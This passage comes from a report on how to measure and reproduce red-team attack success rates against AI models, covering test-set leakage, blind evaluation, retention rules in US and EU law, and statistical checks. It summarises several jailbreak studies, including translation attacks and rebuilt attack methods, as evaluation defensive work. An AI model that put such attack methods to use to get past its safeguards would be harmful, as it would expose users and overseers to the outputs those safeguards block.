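Fresh prompts should match the public ones in topic, style and the share that is harmful. It also helps to run both sets on a model that predates the public prompts. If that model scores the same on both sets, a gap between the newer model's scores is much better evidence of leakage.

### How much to keep private

ISED proposes that evaluators keep part of every test private and use that part as a control. If attacks succeed far more often on the private prompts than on comparable public ones, leakage is a likely cause. Developers can generate new training data from whatever is public, so ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of the test will reduce the risk substantially. It calls the exact amount an open question.

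A larger private set also gives a more precise estimate of the success rate. If a tester withholds 100 prompts and 3 succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%, which is too wide to show whether the public score of 2.0% is misleading. When successes are rare, a private set needs several hundred prompts to be a useful control.

Outsiders can't check a private test set for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues needed access to the prompts from an earlier study to discover that some of the "harmful" ones were harmless. Similar mistakes in a private set could go unnoticed for years. The organization that holds the set can reduce this risk by publishing a dataset record, letting vetted reviewers read a random sample, and replacing part of the set after each release. It can then publish the retired prompts that are safe to share.

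A private test becomes less private each time someone uses it. Testing a hosted model sends the prompts to the developer's servers, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them or train on them. Technical protection may eventually help. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a March agreement between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation. They will research ways to run evaluations while keeping the data, model or benchmark confidential.

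### NIST's blind tests

In July, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps test data away from model developers. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret material.

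NIST's AITE programme is still small and doesn't yet test safety. The *AITE Overview* lists three tests: tuning quantum devices (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000) and recognising public safety events (3,000). In all three, a model has to interpret images. AITE started with results from a single example model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually, but cautions that results from the current three may not carry over to other tasks.

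The same arrangement could work for red-team prompts, with some changes. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad score could opt out. The developer would have to submit the whole system, including its filters. NIST would also need to limit or at least count submissions, since a developer could tune its system to the hidden test using only the scores from repeated submissions.

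### The split record

The release reviewer in the invented case should ask for a record like this one.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Random assignment of individual prompts, with no grouping into families |
| Sizes | 40,000 prompts for safety training; 600 for attack development; 300 labelled answers for judge calibration; 500 prompts for the final test |
| Overlap report | No exact copies. At a similarity of 0.85, 200 matches with 1 success, leaving 9 in 300 (3.0%). At 0.80, 300 matches with 2 successes, leaving 8 in 200 (4.0%) |
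| Coverage of the report | Safety-training data only; overlap with the web data from earlier training unknown |
| Access | Red-team lead and two test engineers throughout; safety-training team until 1 September 2026 |
| Number of uses | Four: three candidate versions and the released one, with the date and score of each |

The overlap arose because the random split put members of the same families on both sides. The access entry is also a concern, because the safety-training team could read the test prompts for a time. The reviewer can check that entry against the file server's logs, and the number of times the test set was used against the run records. If all four scores are close to 2.0%, choosing between the candidates can't have lowered the published figure by much.

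Disclosure forms should accept "unknown" as an entry, as the one proposed by Angulo and colleagues does, so that developers do not have to guess or leave a blank. Their audit of 41 documents found none that addressed all five routes of leakage. It also showed that such forms need clear instructions, because two trained coders often disagreed about whether a field applied to a document. A review body should therefore define each field before asking developers to fill it in, starting with how similar two prompts must be to count as a match.

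## How long to keep the records, and what the law requires

Suppose 40 of the 500 prompts in the invented case name real people, and the developer's privacy team deletes those prompts six months after the test. They produced 4 of the 10 successes. A later reviewer will count 6 successes in 460 prompts, or 1.3%, while the card still reports 2.0%. The developer had a good reason to delete the prompts, but the reviewer can no longer tell whether the card's figure was right.

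If the developer had erased only the text and kept each prompt's number and outcome, the reviewer would still count 10 in 500, but nobody could check the verdicts on the 40 erased answers. Even if the other 460 verdicts were correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% (6 ÷ 500, if none of the 40 succeeded) to 9.2% (46 ÷ 500, if all of them did).

### What a reviewer can check once a record is gone

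The table takes each record in turn and assumes that the others survive.

| Lost record | What a reviewer can still do | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Recount the verdicts; run new prompts of the same kind | Repeat the test; search the training data for these prompts |
| Answers | Send the prompts again and compare the rates | Find out whether the original 10 successes were real |
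| Verdicts | Label the saved answers again | See which answers the developer counted |
| Versions of the labelling guidance | Label the answers under new rules | Tell a judge's mistake from a change of rule |
| Judge model | Compare its saved verdicts with human labels | Use the same judge on the next release |
| Tested system | Relabel and recount the saved answers | Try each prompt ten times instead of once |
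| Test software | Read the exact text sent and received, if the log has it | Rerun the code to find a bug |
| Access logs | Recalculate the score | Check who saw the prompts or changed the file |

The answers are the most valuable of these records for checking a published score, because a reviewer can relabel them years after the developer has retired the model. They also take up little space, since 500 answers of up to 4,000 tokens each come to at most 2 million tokens, or about 8 megabytes of text. The weights of a large model take up far more, and the developer has to guard them against theft for as long as they exist. A developer can therefore reasonably delete the tested system before the answers.

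### Erasing personal data without losing the count

The GDPR requires organisations to keep data about identifiable people no longer than they need it, and it gives people a right to ask for erasure, with exceptions. A developer could argue that it needs the 40 items to defend its score. That argument is strong while a release review is under way and gets weaker every year after the decision. The developer can prepare for deletion in these steps:

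1. Before the test, mark every item that names or describes a real person.
2. While the text still exists, have a second person label those answers without seeing the first verdict, and record both labels.
3. Write an outcome row for each item with its number, source, type of harm, both labels, and the versions of the guidance and the judge.
4. Erase the text everywhere, including backups and any copies held by contractors, outside reviewers or the company that hosts the judge.
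5. Log the date, the reason and the names of the people who approved the deletion.

Backups are the hard part of the fourth step because few companies can edit a single line in an old backup. A common solution is to encrypt each item with its own key and destroy that key when the item is due for deletion, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

Deletion also breaks the check on the file's integrity. If the developer signed a hash of the whole file, erasing one item changes the hash, and a reviewer can't tell a lawful deletion from tampering. The developer can instead add a long random value to the text of each item, hash each item separately, and sign the list of hashes. When it erases an item, it also destroys that item's random value but leaves the hash on the list. The other 460 items still match their hashes. If the developer hadn't added the random value, someone could recover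 a short erased prompt by hashing likely names until one matched.

An outcome row such as "prompt about the mayor of a small town, success" may still identify someone, so its description should be no more specific than the type of harm.

### State laws in the United States

New York came closest to requiring the records a reviewer would need. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the most advanced models. They had to record the tests and results behind their risk assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. An earlier Senate version also required an annual independent audit, but lawmakers dropped the audit before the final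 vote.

New York also dropped its duty to keep replicable test records. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the 2025 article with one that does not include the duty. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's law. California's law has no such duty, so New York's was probably removed in the general rewrite.

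The lost wording also had gaps. It required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and only in enough detail to replicate the procedure, which is less detail than a reviewer needs to reproduce a score. In the invented case, a developer might have argued that it could fully describe how it wrote and graded the 500 prompts without recording the prompts themselves. The bill also didn't require anyone to keep the tested model.

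The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, and the amended New York law have almost the same rules on test records. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which can appear in a system card. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Tests for insults or false news would usually fall outside that definition.

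Both laws let a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty covers only the redacted material. The invented developer would have to keep its 500 prompts for five years if it put them in an appendix and blacked them out, but it could delete them the day after publication if it never wrote the appendix. A developer that keeps no records and publishes a single line therefore has less to retain than one that writes a full account and redacts part of it.

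The duty can also conflict with privacy. If the developer had named the 40 people in the document and redacted the names, it would have to keep the names for five years, long after its privacy team wanted them deleted. Leaving personal data out of the draft is safer.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the five-year rule for redacted information and requires the published summaries to be machine-readable. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

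The audit is of limited help with a red-team score, because the auditor's task is to check whether the developer complied with the law, which doesn't necessarily involve checking any score. The auditor can also see only records that still exist, so if the developer runs a test in January 2028 and deletes the logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives that December will find none. The auditor's files can't serve as a second copy either, because the law lets developers forbid auditors to copy, keep or remove material.

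Developers have their own reason to keep more records than these laws require. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer accused of understating a risk could much more easily show that its 2.0% figure was reasonable if it had kept the answers and verdicts. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 version of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

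Pozza and colleagues point out that New York's new oversight office can issue further reporting and publication requirements, though it is unclear whether it can also require that raw test records be kept.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a legal class for the most capable models, must also conduct and document adversarial testing. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

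The third appendix of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires the evaluations in a full risk assessment to be reproducible. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, code, techniques and conditions, so that others can validate them. A company can demonstrate this, for example, by having an independent party reproduce the results or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. The lighter tests that companies run between full assessments don't have to meet this standard.

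The retention period of at least ten years after the model reaches the market applies to a "detailed description" of the evaluations with their results and strategies. The Code does not mention prompts, answers or logs there. In the invented case, the developer could delete all 500 prompts after release and keep a good description until 2036. An outside laboratory that could reproduce the 2.0% before release would then be unable to do so a year later.

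The AI Office could read the commitments more strictly. The recitals say that companies should interpret them in light of their purpose, so the Office could argue that a description is not detailed enough if nobody can repeat the test from it. Until the Office takes that position, release reviewers shouldn't assume that the raw records will exist.

The same chapter requires a company to send the AI Office a report before release, with all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples from the invented test would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten successes. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need about 130 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

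Records of serious incidents have a separate retention period of at least five years from the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later. According to the recitals, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident. The same is true of red-team logs. If an attack causes harm 18 months after release, investigators will want to know whether any of the 500 prompts resembled it and, if so, what the developer did in response to that prompt.

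The Code bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluator's permission. The evaluator may therefore hold the only copy, so the contract should specify how long the evaluator keeps it.

The Code's Transparency chapter also has a ten-year rule. It covers a standard form describing the model, its training method and its data, but the overview's list of what the form contains doesn't include safety test results.

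| Rule | Test records that developers must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 version (repealed) | Information detailed enough to replicate the testing procedure | Deployment plus five years |
| New York, amended version | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
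| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus five years |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Detailed description of evaluations and their results | Ten years after release |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Documentation of serious incidents | Five years after the incident or the documentation |

The periods also start at different times. If the invented system comes out on 1 November 2026 and the developer retires it two years later, "deployment plus five years" ends on 1 November 2033 and the Code's ten years end on 1 November 2036. The state laws don't specify when the five years for redacted information begin. If they begin at publication, they end on 1 November 2031.

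### How chemical laboratories keep raw data

A safety study's conclusions are hard to trust without its measurements, a problem that chemical regulators faced long before AI developers did. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rules on good laboratory practice for chemical safety studies, and the rules on records are in eCFR's *Reporting of study results*. Laboratories must keep all raw data, protocols, specimens and final reports, with some exceptions for specimens. The minimum period is ten years for studies under a formal test rule or a negotiated agreement, and five years after submission for studies that companies submit under another part of the law.

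Most of these rules would transfer easily to red-team testing. A named person is responsible for the archive, only authorised staff may enter it, and an index makes the material quick to find. The final report must state where the raw data will be stored, which a system card could do in one line. Corrections must identify the changed part, give the reason, and be dated and signed. The change logs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards already do some of this. Laboratories must also keep calibration records for their equipment, and the nearest equivalent is the set of hand-labelled answers that a developer used to measure its judge's errors.

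The EPA's exceptions are just as useful. Laboratories need to keep fragile samples only as long as they can still be evaluated. They may discard blood, soil and certain other specimens after a quality check, but they must keep the data. A developer that relabels the 40 sensitive answers, erases their text and keeps the outcomes follows much the same principle. If a laboratory closes, its records go to the company that sponsored the study, and the EPA must receive written notice. AI testing firms are often young and small, so a contract with one should include a similar clause.

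Red-team data is riskier to keep for a long time than data on a chemical's toxicity, and it needs tighter control over access. A file of working attacks could help a criminal for as long as similar systems remain in use, while old toxicity measurements are rarely dangerous in themselves.

### A retention schedule for the invented case

The schedule below uses the same invented dates, with a test on 21 September 2026, release on 1 November 2026 and retirement on 1 November 2028. For most raw records, it uses the retention period from New York's 2025 version, which was long enough to cover disputes that arise after a model is retired.

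| Record | Keep until | Owner | Deletion step |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, description of the test, every version of the guidance, outcome rows | 1 November 2036 (ten years after release) | Archivist | Legal team confirms that no duty remains |
| Prompts, answers and verdicts without personal data; test software | 1 November 2033 (five years after retirement) | Archivist | Two people approve; erase all copies and backups |
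| Text of the 40 items about real people | 21 March 2027 (six months after the test) | Privacy lead | Relabel, write outcome rows, destroy keys |
| Judge model, if the developer holds its weights, with its validation set | 1 November 2033 | Evaluation lead | Run the old and new judges on the same answers first |
| Tested system, with filters and instructions | 1 November 2029 (one year after retirement), or the end of any audit covering the release, if later | Security lead | Destroy keys; record the hashes of the deleted files |
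| Access logs | 1 November 2034 (one year after the prompts) | Security lead | Check for unexplained access first |
| Deletion log | As long as the card is public | Archivist | Archive with the card |

The archivist shouldn't work for the red team, which has a stake in its own score. Someone other than the archivist should hold the access logs, so that nobody can both alter a file and erase the record of opening it. If another company hosts the judge, the developer can keep only the judge's verdicts and the validation set.

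An incident, dispute or open audit must suspend every deletion date for the records involved. For the 40 sensitive items, the privacy lead should approve each extension separately and set a new end date, because a suspension that nobody reviews can easily become permanent.

The six-month limit on those items leaves little time for outside checks. Reviewers can read the four successes among them only until 21 March 2027, so the developer should state that date in the evidence package.

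## Re-running a score and deciding whether it was reproduced

Suppose the developer in the invented case hands over every record, and a reviewer sends the same 500 prompts to what should be the same system. The reviewer finds 18 successes (3.6%), but the card reports 10 (2.0%). Eight prompts succeeded in both runs, 2 only in the original run, and 10 only in the reviewer's run.

Comparing the results prompt by prompt suggests that something has changed, although the new score alone looks like a pass. It is just inside the original score's 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a rate that comes from a small count), which runs from 1.1% to 3.6%.

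### Four checks of rising cost

Resending the prompts is the third of four checks and should follow the two that take fewer resources. Each check also needs the records listed for the checks above it.

| Check | Records it needs | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total from the stored verdicts | Item-level results; rules for exclusions and for combining attempts | An arithmetic error, missing rows or a different counting rule |
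| Judge the stored answers again | Requests and answers; labelling guidance; judge record | A changed judge, a vague rule or a judge that contradicts itself |
| Run the same prompts again | Unredacted prompts; tested system; run record; test software | A different system, setting or piece of code, or chance |
| Build new prompts by the same recipe | Dataset record with provenance; writers' instructions; selection rules; split record | A score that depends on these particular prompts, or an incomplete recipe |

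Recomputing the total takes minutes and should give exactly 10. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) fixes the timestamp and hashes the inputs, so anyone who reruns its scoring software gets byte-identical result files. Mistakes do get through without such a check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a calculation error in an earlier version.

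Outsiders can rarely make even this check. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources that claimed a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had released the item-level results for the relevant tasks, although such a file is only a few megabytes. Kaur found a similar gap in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

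A score can correctly total its pass/fail verdicts even if some of those verdicts are wrong. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes an old scoring program that could define a test for a piece of code without running it, and so record a false pass. Only scoring the saved answers again would expose that fault. The researchers discarded the old scores, but their release has summary tables without the raw answers, so outsiders can't repeat the scoring.

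Judging answers again with a different method can change a score greatly. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages and scored the results in three ways. A search for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), a trained classifier in 94, and a language model with written criteria in 4 (2.7%). For one tested model, 31 of 50 selected answers had only translated the request back into English. The three methods also handled multiple answers differently. The phrase search counted a case as a success if any answer lacked a refusal, while the classifier scored one answer picked by a separate model. To isolate the judge's effect, a reviewer has to give both judges the same answers.

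A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures this separately from variation in the attack, using φ, a correlation between two lists of yes-or-no outcomes, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no relation. When the same judge scored identical answers twice, φ averaged 0.926, and between 1% and 8% of the verdicts changed. Rerunning the whole attack on an unprotected model gave an average φ of only 0.620, so most of the variation came from the attack. But even 1% of 500 verdicts is 5, which is half of a published score of 10 successes.

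A mismatch in the third check is harder to interpret because it can have many causes. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), results shifted consistently between runs, partly because the researchers had corrected the test code in between. The test also counted a request as a success if any of eleven attacks worked, so a change in one attack could change the overall result. A reviewer who gets 18 successes should compare the hashes of the code and the system before suspecting the developer.

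The fourth check asks whether other people following the same instructions would write prompts that get a similar score. A large gap may mean that the original 500 prompts were unusually easy to refuse, perhaps because of leakage, or that the instructions left something out, such as a rule for dropping weak drafts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well attack methods can be rebuilt from written descriptions. AI agents rebuilt 30 methods, using the original code where it was available. On average, the success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The team retried methods that fell more than 10 points short and kept the better version, which would have raised the average.

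Like the EU's Code of Practice, the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to using the same data and code. Replicability means getting consistent results from newly collected data that addresses the same question. The first check is about reproducibility and the fourth is about replicability. Running the same prompts again falls between them, because it reuses the prompts but generates new answers. A developer that calls a score "reproduced" should therefore say which check it means.

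### Ten successes, then eighteen

If the two runs were independent samples of 500, the difference between them would be unremarkable. The pooled rate is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%, and the usual test gives

z = (0.036 − 0.020) / √(0.028 × 0.972 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.5

Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in eight.

But both runs used the same prompts. Of the 500, 488 had the same outcome both times, so they give no sign of a change in either direction. McNemar's test looks only at the other 12. If nothing had changed, each of these would have been equally likely to succeed in the first run or the second, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 10, in either direction, is

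p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.04

This is moderate evidence that the success rate rose. The reviewer can get this evidence only from item-level results, because many patterns of those results would give the same totals of 10 and 18.

| Succeeded in both runs | Only in the first | Only in the second | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 0.10 |
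| 0 | 10 | 18 | 0.18 |

The changes between the invented runs are concerning because they mostly go one way. The amount of disagreement isn't suspicious in itself, since the runs' φ of 0.59 is close to the average of 0.62 that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found for repeated attacks on an unchanged model.

McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them can determine whether a close result is statistically significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. An approximate version of the test gave p = 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and the exact version gave 0.054. For the invented runs, the approximate version gives 0.02 instead of 0.04. The exact version is safer when few outcomes change.

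Related prompts are a more serious problem. If the 10 new successes were ten wordings of one idea, the reviewer would have counted one change ten times. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions. For four pairs, the test was too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size shown. Allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject raised the number of such pairs to six. The reviewer should therefore read the 12 prompts that changed, not just count them.

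If the original frozen system still exists, a small follow-up test can help find the cause. The reviewer can take the 20 prompts that succeeded at least once and send each one ten more times to both the original system and the one used in the second run, for a total of 400 attempts. A clear difference in success rates would suggest that the systems or their settings differ. Similar rates would make it more likely that the cause was chance or a change in the judge or test code between the two runs.

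### Setting the tolerance beforehand

A reviewer who sees the 3.6% before choosing a rule can justify either verdict. The score is inside the published interval and the ordinary test shows no clear difference, but the paired test shows one. The reviewer and the developer should therefore agree on the rule before the second run.

Counting a score as reproduced when the second result falls inside the first run's interval is a poor rule. That interval is a range for the underlying rate and doesn't account for chance in the second run. If the reviewer drew new prompts of the same kind and nothing else had changed, the second score would still fall outside the first interval about one time in six.

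"No significant difference" is also a poor rule because small tests often miss real differences, so a reviewer who wanted to approve a score could improve its chances by running fewer prompts. Kaur calculates that if two systems have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, testing each on 520 prompts gives only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per system.

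A better test starts with the largest difference that wouldn't affect the release decision, and requires the whole 95% interval for the change to lie within that limit. Suppose the two sides agree on 2 percentage points. For the invented runs, the paired interval is roughly 0.2 to 3.0 points, so the reviewer can't call the score reproduced. But the interval also doesn't prove that the rate rose by more than 2 points, so the reviewer needs more data.

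The agreed difference has to be large enough for the test to measure. If 12 prompts had changed outcome, six in each direction, the interval would have been about 1.4 points either side of zero. A single run of 500 prompts could therefore meet a tolerance of 2 points but not 1. If the score is the share of attempts that succeed, making five attempts per prompt in both runs would shrink the interval to about 0.6 points either side.

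*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives an idea of how much repetition helps. For models with their safety training intact, a safety score from a single run was typically 8.3 points (out of 100) from the average of ten runs, while a score from nine runs was typically 0.9 points from it. The second figure makes repetition look more effective than it is, because the nine runs were among the ten in the average. A developer can avoid this by comparing two separate groups of runs.

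The other checks need their own tolerances. The recomputed total has to match exactly, apart from rounding. The developer can run the judge twice on the stored answers before the review and use the number of changed verdicts as a guide to the tolerance for re-judging them. That tolerance should apply to individual verdicts as well as the total, because five lost successes and five new ones would leave the score at 2.0%.

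### The same prompts or similar ones

The tolerance also depends on whether the claim is about these 500 prompts or about others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) makes the same distinction for ordinary tests. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" as its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. In red-teaming, running the same prompts again checks the equivalent of benchmark accuracy, and writing new ones checks the equivalent of generalized accuracy.

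Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in a score accordingly:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set would give a different score. A tester who repeats the same questions sees only prediction variance, however many times they repeat them.

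The table applies this formula to the three invented patterns used earlier for repeated attempts, each with an average success rate of 2%. The last two columns show the approximate difference that the scores from two runs of an unchanged system should stay within 95% of the time.

| How the chances spread over the 500 prompts | Share of variance from repeated answers | Share from the choice of prompts | Usual gap, same prompts | Usual gap, new prompts |
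|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 2% chance | 100% | 0% | Up to 8.7 successes | Up to 8.7 |
| 50 prompts have a 20% chance, 450 have none | 82% | 18% | Up to 7.8 | Up to 8.7 |
| 10 prompts always succeed, 490 never do | 0% | 100% | None | Up to 8.7 |

In the last row, even an eleventh success on the same prompts would mean that something had changed, but a reviewer who used the tolerance for new prompts would accept 18 successes.

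Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three sets of questions, covering advanced science, varied reasoning tasks and knowledge in several languages. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, as they should be. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models could differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. Evaluators often calculate a simple average and its standard error without specifying which kind of accuracy they mean. This interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

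The publication recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. It can also reveal differences that an average hides. The AI models scored about 83% on two of the reasoning tasks, one about small tables and the other about logical arguments. They answered each table question fairly consistently, but some were much harder than others. On the logic task, more of the variation came from different answers to the same question.

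These methods work only if the questions represent a wider population. For the invented card, that population might be every prompt the same writers could have produced under the same instructions. If the testers picked the 500 prompts because they were interesting, there may be no such population, and the reviewer can check only the score on those prompts.

A difference between two systems is easier to detect when both answer the same questions several times and their results are compared question by question. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models of middling ability need scores about 11 points apart before an unpaired test can distinguish them. Pairing the results and averaging several answers to each problem reduces this gap to between 2 and 4 points. Across many tests, Wang found that prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the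 same question) usually exceeds data noise (variation from the choice of questions) in paired comparisons, so repeating the questions is often worthwhile.

### Repeated runs of AI agents

Agents give testers more to repeat because they take many steps and can fail at any of them. The study by Rabanser and colleagues, on which the earlier Princeton University comment to NIST drew, now covers 15 models released over 24 months. From the five runs of each task, the researchers calculated how consistently each agent succeeded or failed:

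C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It contributes 0.36 if four in five runs have the same result, and 0.04 if three in five do.

The tests were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Consistency was low for all the models, even with the temperature set to zero where possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score, which also covered rephrased instructions, technical faults and the agents' confidence in their own work, improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Two tests are a narrow basis for a conclusion about agents in general, and connecting the models to their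 tools in another way might have given different results.

The study excluded deliberate attacks, and its formula can be misleading in a red-team test. Suppose 50 of the 500 invented prompts succeed in exactly one of five attempts and the rest never do. The success rate is 2.0% of attempts and C is 0.94, which looks very consistent, mostly because 450 prompts always fail. C is only 0.36 for the 50 prompts that sometimes succeed, and a reviewer should ask for that figure too.

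*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated attacks on an agent, running 60 cases three times. The overall success rate was fairly stable, but only 16 of the 30 risk categories had the same number of successes in all three runs. This isn't surprising with an average of two cases per category, but it means that a developer who reproduces the total hasn't confirmed the breakdown by type of harm.

### What a clean result proves

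Suppose a test finds no successes at all and a second run finds none either. Kaur works out how much such a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, a riskier system that fails on a share p of prompts and a safer one that fails on half as many. If the n prompts are independent trials, the riskier system has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of a clean result and the safer one has a (1 − p/2)ⁿ chance. The ratio is

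Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's new odds that the system is the riskier one are the earlier odds times Λ. If Λ is near 1, the clean result hardly changes the odds. The table gives the figures for 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set.

| Failure rate of the riskier system | Its chance of a clean result | Factor by which a clean result favours the safer system |
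|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 |

A clean result is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but almost no evidence that it is below 0.01%. On its own, it puts a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate, or about 1 in 174. That bound is far too high to give much assurance about harms that would be serious even at a rate of one in a million.

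By the same formula, a tester who wants to shift the odds by a factor of ten needs 458 prompts if the riskier rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur bases the required factor on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the reviewer starts with even odds, a clean result has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

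Kaur concludes that if the riskier system fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result and a single failure in 520 prompts both favour the safer system, though the clean result is stronger evidence. The riskier system would have failed about five times, so a single failure favours the safer one by a factor of about 7. If the riskier system's failure rate is 0.1%, a single failure favours the riskier system by a factor of 1.5. These factors don't account for how bad the failure is. Reviewers could reasonably base a release decision on one answer that would help someone build a weapon, whatever the failure rate.

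The calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent, and related prompts usually aren't. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, the figure is 153. An expert who sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, because the messages aren't independent attempts. Repeating a clean test on the same 520 prompts doesn't produce 1,040 independent trials either. It may reveal prompts that succeed occasionally, but it tests no new ones.

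A skilled attacker can provide more evidence from fewer trials. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine, as much as they would after a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts when the riskier rate is 0.1%. If the campaign would also break 85% of safe systems, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate how often the campaign breaks unsafe systems, a tester can run it against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur believes that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. The rate for safe systems is even harder to establish.

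### When a reproduced score is still invalid

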